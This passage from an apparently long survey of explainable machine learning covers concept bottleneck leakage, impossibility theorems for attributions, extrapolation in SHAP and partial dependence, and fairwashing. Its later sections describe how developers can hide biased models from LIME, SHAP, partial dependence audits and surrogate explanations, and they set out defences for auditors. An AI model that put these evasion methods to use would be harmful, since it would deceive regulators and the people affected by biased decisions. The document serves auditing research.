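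To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises wrong label predictions when all concepts are set to their true values. The main experiment uses 22 of the usual 112 concepts in CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. A model with 500 unnamed units beside the 22 concepts reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a model with minimal leakage. Both models recognised the concepts about equally well, and the first model's accuracy rose as the experimenter corrected its concepts. For each species, the lists of the five largest weights in the two models' heads had 4.3 entries in common on average, nearly as many as the lists from two training runs of the low-leakage model (4.5). Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0, and corrections barely changed the accuracy of models of this kind.

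These results refute the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless. They are weaker evidence that the leaky model is equally interpretable. About 26 points of its accuracy come from units without names, and 500 small weights can determine a prediction even if the five largest look familiar. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, no model's concepts fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse whether a prediction is correct with whether the concepts account for it. A model without leakage may misidentify the bird, but its concepts still account for what it predicted.

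Leakage can also make a model respond well to corrections. CEM keeps two vectors per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, training had put more information about the label into the vector that matches the concept's true value. On those datasets, correcting a concept also gives the model extra information about the label. They also cite evidence that a CEM stays about as accurate on CUB after losing up to 90% of its concepts.

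Leaked information may be less reliable on new cases. In the robot benchmark, the training data covered six of ten foot types, and the concept list named only those six. CEM was 8 points more accurate than the standard model before any correction, so the extra information helped. But in four runs that Skirzyński and colleagues examined, its accuracy was about 90% on robots with foot types from the training data and between 71% and 83% on the others. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that changes in the data can harm interventions on leaky models. Espinosa Zarlenga also does not try to rebut the worry that leakage helps models exploit accidental correlations, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

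### What the remedies cost

Hard concepts turn 0.6 and 0.9 into the same 1. This reduces accuracy only slightly when the concept list is long. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared hard and soft models on three image datasets with 112 to 892 concepts. The hard models were 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 points less accurate, and the first difference is within the variation between runs. Espinosa Zarlenga's gap of 26 points shows that preventing leakage can reduce accuracy much more when most of the concepts are missing.

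Raising λ reduces leakage in soft models, but only down to a floor, and raising it too far makes label predictions less accurate. On TabularToy, Parisini and colleagues found that only three of five training runs exceeded 90% accuracy when λ was 10 or more.

Park keeps binary concepts and a linear head but models how concepts occur together. The network assigns each image to a mixture of hidden classes, each with a typical combination of concepts, so correcting one concept updates the others. This model beat both the hard and the soft version on all three datasets, with 72.4% on CUB against 67.3% and 67.5%. A training step took roughly two to three times as long as for a hard model. Park reports that the model does not leak, but this claim deserves a separate check. The prediction averages over many possible concept combinations, so it still depends on the concept probabilities, which training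 adjusts partly to predict the label.

When an interaction between named concepts causes leakage, a head that includes the interaction removes the need for leakage. The head 10 + 4A + 3B + 8AB fits the drug example with hard concepts, and correcting A for the patient on both drugs gives 25, the right value. This head is no longer additive, but the interaction is visible in the 8AB term.

Parisini and colleagues recommend fitting heads of increasing complexity to the true concepts before training the full model, to find out which problem one has. If a linear head does badly and a flexible one does well, the concepts interact. If every head does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete. In that case, if no further annotations are available, they would conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based model, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga would add a residual and accept a partial explanation.

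## What theorems rule out for per-feature attributions

The failures described so far came from particular models, but theorems also set more general limits on attributions. One common question is how a model's output responds to a small change in one feature. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that when models are flexible enough, no way of reading Shapley values can guarantee a better answer than random guessing. Two theorems from 2026 set other limits, one on ranking correlated features and the other on computing explanations that carry a guarantee.

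### One attribution, opposite behaviours

The 2022 theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction over a chosen set of baseline inputs:

Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. For an additive model, the two properties together leave only one possible attribution, the height of the feature's curve above its average:

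φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

Marginal Shapley values have both properties. Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, also has them if the model is smooth enough. For each feature, it averages the output's slope with respect to that feature along a straight line from a baseline input to the case, then multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases slightly, with the other features fixed. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule h, which turns them into a probability of answering "falls". Bilodeau and colleagues judge the rule by its worst case:

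specificity = the smallest value of 1 − h over all models whose output rises

sensitivity = the smallest value of h over all models whose output falls

They prove that for any rule

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Guessing already reaches the limit, since a coin flip scores ½ on both measures and always answering "falls" scores 0 and 1. The same limit holds for other pairs of local behaviours, such as "the output responds to this feature" and "the output ignores it". The theorem requires that some baseline inputs lie outside the range of small changes, and that the class of models can combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

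The proof is easiest to see with a single feature, spread evenly between −2 and 2. The case to explain has the value 0, and the user asks about changes of up to 1 in either direction. Each row below gives one model's output at five points, with straight lines in between:

| Feature value | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| Falling model | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −9 |
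| Flat model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

All three models output 0 for this case and −1 on average, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1. But as the feature increases from −1 to 1, the first model's output rises, the second's falls and the third's stays constant. Someone who knows only the prediction and the attribution cannot tell which of the three models produced them.

The general proof works the same way. For any local behaviour and any attribution, one can adjust the model's slope outside the local range until the average gives that attribution. Models can also behave identically near the case but have different attributions. If the flat model's last value were 0 instead of −8, its attribution would drop from 1 to 0, although its behaviour near the case would stay the same.

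Each of these models has only one feature, so none contains an interaction. The problem is therefore separate from the cancellation between a main effect and a share of an interaction. It arises because an attribution compares the prediction with an average that includes distant inputs, while the user is asking about nearby ones. A plot of the whole curve would answer the user's question, but the attribution reduces the curve to one number.

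Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of such a conclusion from a study of cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result. The theorem does not strictly cover this example, because the proof needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. The conclusion is still unsafe, because a yes-or-no feature can have a Shapley value of zero when its effects cancel out.

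### Tests on trained networks

Training might never produce models like the three in the table, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether attributions do better on ordinary networks. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess endings, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks on each dataset, differing only in their random starting point, and explained 20 test cases per network. They moved the value of each feature they examined up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded the output.

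These records supplied the right answers for two tasks. The recourse task, named after advice to people who want a different decision, was to determine whether raising or lowering the feature gives the higher output. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output varied unusually strongly as the feature changed. The team used the signed attribution for the first task and its size for the second, trying 40 cut-offs.

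SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as the plain gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image features were ten randomly chosen pixels, and few people read an image explanation one pixel at a time, so the tabular results are more relevant. Both tasks favour local methods because they concern small changes, but people do use SHAP to answer such questions.

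### Querying the model directly

A user who can run the three models in the table can instead tell them apart by evaluating each at 0 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this into a procedure for detecting whether a feature matters near a case. The user samples values within the range of interest, runs the model on each, and checks whether the output changes.

The procedure never reports that the output depends on a feature when it doesn't. When the output does depend on the feature, each evaluation lowers the chance of missing it, as long as there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Such a limit does not help attributions, because the proof still holds when the models it constructs have bounded slopes.

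The number of evaluations needed to detect a change in output grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For one feature, a dozen evaluations can be enough. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability, when each feature may move by 5% and the output's slope is at most 1. An additive model would need far fewer because one could test each feature separately, but when features interact, the output may respond only to particular combinations.

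### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee fails in the worst case, so a rule could still work for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues examine one average case, the functions axⁿ − x at the point x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope disagree in sign for between 25% and 50% of these functions, an error rate that is poor but still better than chance. The proof also needs the feature to average zero, a condition missing from the statement.

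Restricting the class of models can also help. If the user knows that the model is linear, the attributions reveal its slopes. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study weaker restrictions in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction alone allows. Marginal SHAP values are informative in this sense for decision trees of limited depth but not for trees of unlimited depth.

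The SHAP values for a case depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that exactly match the case in at least one feature. A tree of unlimited depth can change its predictions on any finite set of other inputs while keeping those quantities fixed. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so it cannot do this once the set is large enough.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative even for GAMs whose curves are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP recovers each curve's centred value exactly, but only at one point, and the rest of the curve can take almost any shape. Their positive result is modest. For trees of depth 20, the proof rules out a pattern of predictions only once there are more than a million other cases to predict, and ruling out one pattern may not answer the user's question.

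The theorem does not affect the use of Shapley values to divide up a prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues prove it only for marginal SHAP, though they expect a similar result for conditional SHAP.

### Ranking features when good models disagree

Many reports use attributions only to rank features by importance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j more importance, measured for example by the average size of its SHAP values. A stable ranking stays the same after retraining. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to the other use of "complete" for attributions that sum to the prediction.

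To prove this, suppose one good model gives more importance to feature j than to feature k, and another gives more to k than to j. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say j above k. A stable ranking must then keep that order for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

The proof assumes that good models disagree about which feature matters more, so the result depends mainly on showing that they do. Caraker and colleagues show that if j and k play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping the two inputs in any model produces a new model that predicts equally well on average and gives k the importance that j had. A training procedure with no built-in preference will therefore rank each feature first half the time. The argument also works for independent features, as long as they are interchangeable. Correlation makes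 the problem worse because it lets equally accurate models divide the importance very unevenly.

Correlated features may rarely change order in importance rankings if their importance clearly differs. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance did so in only 2%. Of all 435 pairs of features, 162 changed order more than 10% of the time. Some of this came from using a different split of the data for each model, and the number fell to 102 with the data fixed.

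It is unclear how much two features must differ in importance for their ranking to be stable. For features with a correlation of 0.9 whose true effects differ by 0.2, one of the paper's simulations gives a reversal rate of 48% and another gives zero.

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average each feature's importance over many separately trained models. Interchangeable features then have the same expected importance, and the analyst reports them as tied. In simulations, averaging over 25 models cut reversals within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Reversals fell more slowly for the breast cancer pair, where the rate was 45% for averages of ten models, 30% for 25 and zero for 50. The rate probably reached zero because there were only 50 models to draw from; by the paper's formula, getting it down to 5% takes about 120.

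Averaging discards the order within each tied group, and the result no longer describes any single model. Caraker and colleagues argue that little is lost, since retraining would have changed that order anyway. This is a good argument when the aim is to learn about the data. But a bank decides on loans with one particular model, and whether that model relies more on income or on the debt-to-income ratio doesn't depend on how other models might have turned out. For uses such as debugging, Caraker and colleagues recommend also reporting the single model's values, with a warning that the order is unstable.

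### The smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction

Some researchers have replaced attributions with explanations that come with a proof. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class under any permitted change to the other features. The full set of features always qualifies, so the useful explanation is the smallest such set.

For a neural additive model, this set is fairly easy to find. One calculates how far each feature could push the score towards the other class, then leaves features free, starting with the smallest push, as long as their total stays within the margin. This works because the pushes add up, which they may not do when features interact. In the bleeding model, for a patient on both drugs, changing drug A can lower the score by 12 and changing drug B can lower it by 11, but changing both lowers it by 15, not 23. With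 interactions, one therefore has to examine sets of features, and the number of sets doubles with every added feature.

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They study models of the form

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T)

where each term is a neural network that sees only the features in a small set T. The order of the model is the size of its largest set, so a neural additive model has order 1 and a GA2M has order 2. For some fixed order, finding the smallest sufficient explanation is as hard as for unrestricted neural networks. More precisely, it is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, which places it above the NP-complete problems, themselves thought to have no efficient solution. Even with a solver that answered any NP-complete question in one step, the number of calls would, under standard assumptions, grow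 faster than any polynomial in the worst case. An additive model needs only about as many calls as it has features.

The proof translates a known hard problem about logical formulas into such a model, with one network term for each clause. The clauses' fixed maximum length sets the order of the interactions. Refaeli and colleagues do not state that length, so their theorem does not show that pairwise interactions alone make the problem hard.

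They also identify two conditions under which the number of solver calls again grows only linearly with the size of the model. The first is a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets terms that share a free feature choose different values for it. Suppose two terms share a free feature. One contributes −2 when the feature is 0 and 3 when it is 1, and the other contributes 3 when it is 0 and −2 when it is 1. Their total is always 1, so the feature cannot change the prediction. Under the stricter definition, both terms can contribute −2, for a total of −4, and the explanation fails. Any set of features that meets the stricter definition is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

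The second condition is that the features fall into small clusters, with no interactions between clusters. The method then finds the smallest explanation under the ordinary definition. Limiting the order of interactions does not ensure small clusters, because a chain of pairwise interactions can link all the features into one cluster.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets with pairwise models, allowing only small changes to the inputs. They compared the results with those of a standard method that removes features one by one as long as the guarantee holds. With clustered interactions, their explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets, as the theorem guarantees. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, these explanations contained 21% of the features on average, compared with 55% and 62% for two versions of the standard method. The clustered models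 were about as accurate as models with every possible pair. Under the stricter definition, their explanations were the smallest on only four datasets, although the method was usually much faster.

Each solver call can itself be slow, and Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art networks. A sufficient explanation also doesn't show how its features combine. If it contains both drugs, a doctor knows that together they guarantee the prediction, but not whether their effects are additive or interact.

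## Explanations that depend on unrealistic inputs

When features are correlated, many of the inputs used to compute an attribution do not correspond to real cases. Partial dependence, marginal Shapley values and permutation importance can all combine an age of 22 with a driving licence held for decades, and the explanation then depends partly on the model's output for that impossible driver.

### One empty cell

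Suppose a model predicts insurance claims per 100 drivers from age and driving experience:

| | New licence | Licence held for decades |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | 20 (40% of drivers) | u (no such drivers) |
| Aged 60 | 14 (10% of drivers) | 10 (50% of drivers) |

Among drivers with new licences, the model predicts 6 more claims at age 22 than at 60. Half of all drivers have new licences, so partial dependence weights the two columns equally. The partial dependence is (14 + 10)/2 = 12 at age 60 and (20 + u)/2 at age 22, where u is the model's output for the empty cell.

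An additive model has to output 16 there because its four-point difference is zero, and its age curve then shows the correct gap of 6. A model with an interaction can output any value u there. If u is 4, the age curve is flat, and if u is 40, the curve shows a gap of 18. Yet all three models agree on the prediction for every real driver.

The gap in the licence curve also changes, from 4 points with u at 16 to 8.8 points with u at 4. An age effect that disappears from one plot can therefore reappear in another as an effect of experience.

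### What models do where they have no data

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue that permutation importance tends to overrate correlated features because it makes the model extrapolate. Their example is a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. When the pregnancy column is shuffled, the model makes predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. In 2021 they published a revised version with Zhou, titled *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

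In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the ninth had a weight of 1.2. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three features of equal weight, and often above the ninth. Linear regression kept the right order, because the bias requires a flexible model as well as correlated features. For a linear model, the expected importance of a feature is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, whatever the correlations, because the model's slope is the same on unrealistic inputs as on real ones.

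A simpler simulation shows how shuffling can make an irrelevant feature look important in a forest. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, x₂ has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Near the data, the forest's predictions correctly do not depend on x₂. But a point with high x₁ and low x₂ has no close neighbours, so each tree groups it with real cases that share either its high x₁ or its low x₂. The forest's prediction there does depend on x₂. Shuffling x₂ creates many such points, so x₂ looks important. Neural networks fail differently, because their predictions away from the data vary widely from one training run to the next.

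The errors can be far larger when a model contains explicit interactions. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise product terms to the Boston housing data. It was the most accurate of the three models they selected, explaining about 92% of the variance on test data. For one house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, but SHAP gave the local tax rate a value of $448,000. The predictions averaged to compute that value included a price of −$1 million. Without the product terms, impossible combinations of features would not have affected the SHAP value.

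Permutation importance was just as distorted. The share of land zoned for large plots scored about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues shuffled it while keeping the inputs realistic, its score fell to 0.72. They report that extrapolation had little effect overall on their neural network and random forest, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

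### Hiding a biased rule from LIME and SHAP

These errors are accidental, but a dishonest developer can cause them on purpose. If an explanation method generates inputs that don't look like real cases, the developer can build a model that gives biased answers to real cases and harmless answers to the generated ones. Anyone who uses the method then sees an explanation of the harmless behaviour.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this on data about defendants (COMPAS), US communities and German loan applicants. They built models that followed a biased rule on real cases but used an unrelated feature on generated ones. The biased rule used only race or, for the loans, only gender. In the next table, "misled" is the share of unseen cases in which the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first. "Kept" is the share in which the altered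 model made the same prediction as the biased rule.

| Data | LIME misled | Kept | SHAP misled | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

LIME failed almost completely. In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) suggest that one reason is that it uses random noise, which can create impossible values of a single feature, such as an age that is not a whole number. Such values are easy to recognise even when the features are independent.

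The SHAP results are less clear-cut. On the communities data, the attack had to change a quarter of the predictions to deceive SHAP in every case. It was also less effective when the harmless behaviour depended on whether two unrelated features differed, removing race from first place in only 67% of cases on the COMPAS data and 71% on the communities data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP values having a fixed total, which tends to spread the credit over several features. The harmless behaviour was a pure interaction, so its two features had to share the credit, and race could more easily outrank each of them.

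Changing LIME's settings did not expose the attack, but changing the explanation method sometimes did, since SHAP exposed models designed to produce misleading LIME explanations. The attack also failed when the model could not distinguish generated cases from real ones. This is the main argument for explanation methods that generate realistic inputs.

### Flattening a partial dependence curve

Xin and colleagues extended the idea from single predictions to partial dependence plots. They used data on about 100,000 French car insurance policies and a model that predicts the number of claims from 14 features. Driver's age has a correlation of 0.92 with the time since the driver got a licence, so a plot that varies age alone must include many drivers who could not exist. They altered the model's outputs for such inputs, which flattened the curves for driver's age and vehicle value at the same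 time. They did the same for age and race in a model trained on COMPAS data, where the strongest correlation with age was only −0.58.

Flattening a curve has a cost, because the altered model sometimes mistakes a real case for an artificial one and changes its prediction. Xin and colleagues measured both sides on unseen data. One measure was the share of real cases that the altered model treated as real, and whose predictions it therefore kept. The other was

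accuracy of attack = 1 − (distance from altered curve to target) / (distance from original curve to target)

A model that treats more inputs as artificial can bring the curve closer to its target, but it keeps fewer of the original predictions. This trade-off appeared in both datasets, except for age in the insurance data, where over part of the range treating fewer inputs as artificial also brought the curve closer to its target.

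Several weak correlations can be enough for an attack, though a less precise one. In a simulation by Xin and colleagues, every pair of the six features had a correlation of 0.3, which is hard to see on a scatter plot. The outcome depended equally on the first five features and not at all on the sixth. They aimed for a flat curve for the first feature and a steep one for the sixth, and the altered model kept 92.09% of the original predictions on average. The curves bent away from their targets because an unusual combination of values is hard to recognise when the plotted feature is near its mean.

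The 92% figure also doesn't show how far the other 8% of predictions moved. To bring an average to its target, the model may have to produce extreme outputs for artificial inputs, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that these outputs can fall outside the plausible range. If the model misclassifies a real customer as artificial, that customer could receive an absurd price, which might reveal the manipulation.

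An attacker can also alter the audit data and leave the model unchanged. *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek, 2021) shows that this can change partial dependence curves, and complex models were especially vulnerable.

### Plots in insurance regulation

US state regulators use these plots when they review insurance prices. They write common guidance through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), part of that guidance, lists what a regulator may need when an insurer prices car or home policies with random forests or boosted trees. It calls for a rational explanation of each relationship and at least one plot for every variable, which can be a partial dependence, Shapley or accumulated local effects plot. It warns that partial dependence assumes the plotted variable is independent of the others in the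 model.

The guidance ranks each item by when a reviewer needs it. The plots are at level 1, needed to begin a review. The correlation matrix is at level 3, for cases where earlier answers leave concerns unresolved. The guidance comments that high correlation is less of an issue for tree-based models than for linear ones. This is reasonable advice about fitting trees, but a reviewer who has only the plots cannot tell how many impossible drivers were used to compute them. Level 1 also includes documentation complete enough to reproduce the rate for any theoretical customer, which is more useful against manipulation. Not every item is required in every filing, and states apply their own laws.

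NAIC's review material still includes the tree guidance. Its draft manual for model reviewers, NAIC (2025), attaches the original white paper and all adopted appendices. Regulators are also developing broader oversight. Mitchell Williams (2026), a law firm, reports that 11 or 12 states were field-testing a tool for assessing how insurers govern their AI systems. Comments on a framework for pricing models from outside suppliers closed on 5 August 2026, according to NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2026). Silverstein (2026) describes the proposal, as it stood in March, as combining registration with regulatory review.

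### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to generate only realistic inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. They prove that the new inputs follow the same distribution as the data if the features depend on each other in the way jointly normal variables do (a Gaussian copula). A second method, which uses synthetic copies of features called knockoffs, has the same guarantee but worked less well on the Boston data, where it reduced the importance of the zoning variable only from 220 to 54.

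Realistic shuffling also changes the meaning of a feature's score, which then measures only the information that the other features lack. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature example, a correlation of 0.9 lowers the true score of the first feature from 0.167 to 0.033, although its weight is still 1. This is a serious drawback in an audit for discrimination. If other features predict race well, race can get a low score even in a model that uses only race.

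Hooker and Mentch also recommend refitting the model without the feature, or with the feature shuffled, and measuring the loss of accuracy. In a random forest for bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but unimportant after refitting. However, refitting measures how much accuracy a new model loses without the feature, not how much the model under review uses it.

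Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots avoid most unrealistic inputs by changing a feature only slightly. The method divides the feature's range into narrow intervals, moves the real cases in each interval from one end to the other, averages the change in the prediction, and adds up these averages. For the earlier product x₁x₂ of two normal features with correlation r, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂. The average of x₂ at a given x₁ is rx₁, so the ALE curve is ½rx₁². At r = 0.9 this is close to the parabola in the best additive approximation, whereas partial dependence is flat. The ALE plot better describes the model's behavior where the data lie, but it still shows an interaction as an effect of x₁ alone.

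Individual curves can expose an attack that an average hides. In the driver table with u = 4, moving from age 22 to 60 lowers the prediction by 6 for drivers with new licences and raises it by 6 for the rest. On the COMPAS data, Xin and colleagues found that plotting all the individual curves helped to reveal the manipulation, but adding just the 10th and 90th percentile curves was much less revealing. They also expect an attacker could make the anomalies harder to see.

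Another check is whether the inputs lie within the range of the training data. Checking one feature at a time would miss a 22-year-old who has held a licence for decades, because each value is ordinary on its own. It would also have missed the attack by Xin and colleagues, which used only feature values that occur in the training data. Hooker and Mentch mark the part of each individual curve that is plausible given the case's other features. This requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which they knew only because they had simulated the data.

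Averaging over only the plausible inputs creates a different error. In the driver table, this method compares real 22-year-olds, who average 20, with real 60-year-olds, who average about 10.7. Nobody can manipulate the gap of 9.3 by changing the prediction in the empty cell, but the method attributes the whole gap to age when part of it is due to experience.

Such a comparison is still a strong test for hidden discrimination. Slack and colleagues' altered COMPAS models agreed with a purely racial rule on at least 91% of unseen cases, so a table of predictions by race would have exposed them. An auditor can separate age from experience by comparing real drivers of different ages who have equally new licences, which gives the correct 6 points. In the example, this relies on the 10% of drivers who are 60 and have new licences. If age and experience were more strongly correlated, there might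 be nobody to compare.

These comparisons require predictions for real customers and data that the developer has not altered. Xin and colleagues assume that the regulator cannot inspect the code. With the full documentation that the NAIC's guidance describes, a regulator could calculate the rates independently and see directly how the model treats drivers who do not exist.

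## Fairwashing: explaining an unfair model with a fairer substitute

To flatten a partial dependence curve, an insurer has to change its model's outputs for impossible drivers. A company can also mislead an auditor without changing its model, by presenting a surrogate that looks fairer than the model it imitates. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing*. It works because many simple surrogates can imitate the same black box about equally well but treat groups of people differently, so the company can choose one that makes the model look fair.

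### A surrogate that errs where the bias is

Suppose a bank's model approves loans for men who earn at least 30,000 and for women who earn at least 40,000. The bank has 100 applicants:

| Income | Men | Women | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 20 | 20 | Rejects all | Rejects all |
| 30,000 to 39,999 | 10 | 10 | Approves only the men | Approves all |
| 40,000 or more | 20 | 20 | Approves all | Approves all |

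The model approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. The surrogate, "approve anyone who earns at least 30,000", approves 60% of both. It matches 90 of the 100 decisions, so its fidelity is 90%. Its ten errors are all women whom the bank rejected while approving men with the same income. Income and gender interact in the model's decisions, because a rise from 35,000 to 45,000 changes the outcome only for women. The surrogate leaves out gender, so it cannot show this interaction.

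An equally faithful surrogate can also exaggerate the gap. If ten of the women in the top band earn less than 45,000, a surrogate that sets the women's threshold at 45,000 also gets ten decisions wrong, but it shows a gap of 40 points instead of 20. A surrogate with 90% fidelity can therefore show any gap from 0 to 40 points.

Small groups are especially easy to misrepresent. If a group makes up a share p of all cases, a surrogate can close a gap g by changing decisions in that group and getting only a share g·p of all decisions wrong. If women were 10% of the applicants, errors on 2% of the decisions would hide the 20-point gap, and fidelity would be 98%.

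A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still be misleading. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves this with two features that are always equal. The model uses the one that the law or the public would forbid, and the surrogate uses the other, so they agree on every real case.

### Rationalizing a model or a single decision

Aïvodji and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In model rationalization, the company looks for a readable model c that imitates the black box b on a set of cases X and is fairer there:

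unfairness(c, X) < unfairness(b, X)

In outcome rationalization, it explains the decision about one person, and c has to be fairer only among cases similar to that person's. The paper measures unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

|P(ŷ = 1 | group 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | group 0)|

To produce such explanations, the team wrote an algorithm called LaundryML. It searches for rule lists, which are short chains of if-then rules, that minimise

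(1 − β) · (share of decisions wrong) + β · unfairness + λ · (number of rules)

A larger β puts more weight on looking fair. The algorithm returns many candidates, and the company can choose among them.

Aïvodji and colleagues first considered a hypothetical group of people who sue and demand a single explanation for all the decisions made about them. The black boxes were random forests. On Adult Income, a set of US census records used to predict who earns over $50,000, the forest's gap between men and women was 0.13. They found a rule list with a gap of 0.058 and a fidelity of 90.8%. On ProPublica's data about reoffending, the forest's gap between racial groups was 0.17 and the surrogate's was 0.080, but fidelity was only 74.8%. That surrogate contradicts about a quarter of the forest's decisions, so many of the people suing could see that it didn't match the decision they received.

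The second test covered individual complaints from 2,634 women in the census data and 285 Black defendants. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list that matched the decision in each case. For the women, all these lists had zero unfairness. The result mainly shows how little fidelity requires when explaining a single decision, since the list only has to agree with that decision. For example, a rule that rejects everybody nearby would agree with a rejection and have no gap between groups.

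### New people and new models

A surrogate tailored to one group of complainants might fail on the next. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, tested this on four datasets, with four kinds of black box and four definitions of fairness. They trained logistic regressions to imitate each black box with less than half its unfairness:

| Data | Groups compared | Black boxes' gap in favourable predictions | Surrogates' fidelity |
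|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | Over 92% |
| Bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and others | 0.09–0.10 | Over 96% |
| COMPAS | Black and white defendants | 0.24–0.28 | Over 81% |
| Credit card default | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | Over 90% |

The credit card result is weak evidence because halving a gap of 0.03 requires changing fewer than 1% of decisions. COMPAS had by far the largest gaps, and its surrogates were the least faithful.

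The surrogates' fidelity and unfairness were about the same on people they had not been built to explain as on those they had. The surrogates also often transferred to other black boxes. One that imitated a neural network on the census data with 95% fidelity matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95% of decisions. This is unsurprising, because models trained on the same data tend to agree, but it means a company could keep using an old explanation after updating its model. An auditor therefore cannot rely on a drop in fidelity, either on new people or after an update, to expose the deception.

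Aïvodji and colleagues therefore propose calculating the range of unfairness among all surrogates above a chosen fidelity. In the bank example, the range at 90% fidelity is 0 to 40 points, so an auditor can't treat a surrogate with no gap as evidence that the model is fair. They found a wider range on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which is consistent with fairwashing having been easier on Adult Income.

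### How readers respond

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a misleading surrogate changes people's trust in a model for bail decisions. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model from readable rules that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted. They showed each of 41 of the students either the model or one of three surrogates, and asked whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

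| What students saw | Race and gender | Wanted features | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Shown | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Shown | Shown | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Absent | Shown | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast is large. It also appeared even though the students were warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. When Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students explore different explanations, including ones broken down by race and gender, only one trusted the model.

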